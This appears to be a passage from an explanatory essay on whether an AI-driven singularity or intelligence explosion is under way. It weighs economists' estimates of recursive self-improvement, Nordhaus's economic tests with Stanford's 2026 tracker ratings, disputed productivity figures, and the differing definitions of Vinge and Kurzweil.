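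Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but are getting stronger. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, expanded on this in a note for METR (2026), where they call their estimates "very loose". They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is close to the assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. An acceleration might run out of data, computing power or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want the companies to publish more of the data that would help settle the question.

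Whitfill and Cunningham avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean different things by it. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists. Others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential, or for machines that do all the work without people. So a company can announce that recursive self-improvement has begun without claiming an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

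*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to compare the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. As with an epidemic, the early stages can be easy to miss. If the number were 1.1, an extra gain of 1% in one generation of models would become only 2.6% ten generations later, so the lack of a visible acceleration is weak evidence that an explosion hasn't started. Rapid improvement in 2026 is also weak evidence that one has, because progress can be fast for other reasons, such as companies spending more.

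### Nordhaus's tests

Runaway technological progress that changed how people live should eventually show up in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) set the threshold for a singularity at economic growth of 20% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in less than four years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%.

He argued that whether growth accelerates depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, chiefly labour. If the price of computing halves relative to labour and firms respond by using 2.4 times as much computing per worker, their spending on it rises relative to wages, but if they use only 1.4 times as much, it falls. In the first case, computers take over a growing share of production, and growth accelerates because computers also help to make more computers. In the second, computing becomes so cheap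 that it hardly matters, and growth depends on whatever is still scarce.

Nordhaus simulated the first kind with a fixed number of workers and capital that improves by 10% a year. After about seventy years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Wages also soared, because total income grew faster than workers' share of it shrank toward zero.

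He then checked American data for six things the simulation led him to expect. Brynjolfsson's group at Stanford now tracks three of them every month.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but a century away | Strong evidence |
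| Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative | Not tracked: could go either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rising productivity | Negative | Not tracked: hard to measure |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests were positive, both weakly. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would not reach 80%, the level at which growth took off in the simulation, until around 2100. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he reached the same conclusion in the 2021 journal version.

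The Stanford group has added further measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. It rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence" overall. The group asks whether each measure is unusually high compared with a trend that is flat after 2010. A measure can therefore count as strong evidence just by climbing as it had for decades, and both of the strong ones did this. If nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three of the twelve should have scored mild or strong by chance. Six did, but several of them measure much the same thing.

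Productivity is the most disputed of these signs. Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and thought the gains from AI were starting to arrive. He cautioned that confirming this would take several more periods of growth, and by July his group's tracker showed no break from recent levels. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the figures look more like 2009, when productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell, than like the 1990s, when output sped up. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, an economy growing at 2.7% a year would take 26 years to double.

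Nordhaus's tests would work best for a singularity that spreads slowly through the whole economy. They could easily miss an intelligence explosion inside one company, because it would hardly show up in national accounts until the results reached factories and shops. Nordhaus thought that the displacement of workers would "flash warning signals" and leave time to prepare, but Vinge thought that even the researchers might not see the singularity coming. Economic data can therefore reassure people only if Nordhaus is right that there would be early warning.

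### What would count as a singularity?

Vinge's definition of the singularity requires a superhuman mind, and as of late 2026 nobody has shown that one exists. In 2005 he described the essential change as creativity and intellect that surpass those of present-day humans, and in 2007 he wrote of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that beats every mathematician but can't run a company wouldn't qualify, nor would an economic boom.

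Kurzweil's definition, a pace of change that people can't follow without enhancing their minds, is harder to apply because it has no agreed threshold. Nobody can follow every science now, and most people use machines they couldn't explain. A stricter test would be whether specialists without enhancements can still follow their own fields. Many can, though they increasingly use AI to do it.

A singularity could easily happen in one of these senses and not in another. If a company built a machine in 2030 that surpassed the best people at everything, but kept it in a laboratory while the economy grew at 3%, Vinge's singularity would have happened just within his deadline, but not Kurzweil's or Nordhaus's. If instead thousands of specialised systems pushed growth above 20% a year, and none of them was a greater-than-human mind, Nordhaus's would have happened, and perhaps Kurzweil's, but not Vinge's.

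In the 1998 exchange with Finney and colleagues, Vinge listed as one possible outcome that the singularity doesn't happen "or is not recognizable". At the 1982 conference where he first used the word, an audience member had told him that one version, a gentle merging of people and their machines into a larger organism, had already happened centuries earlier.
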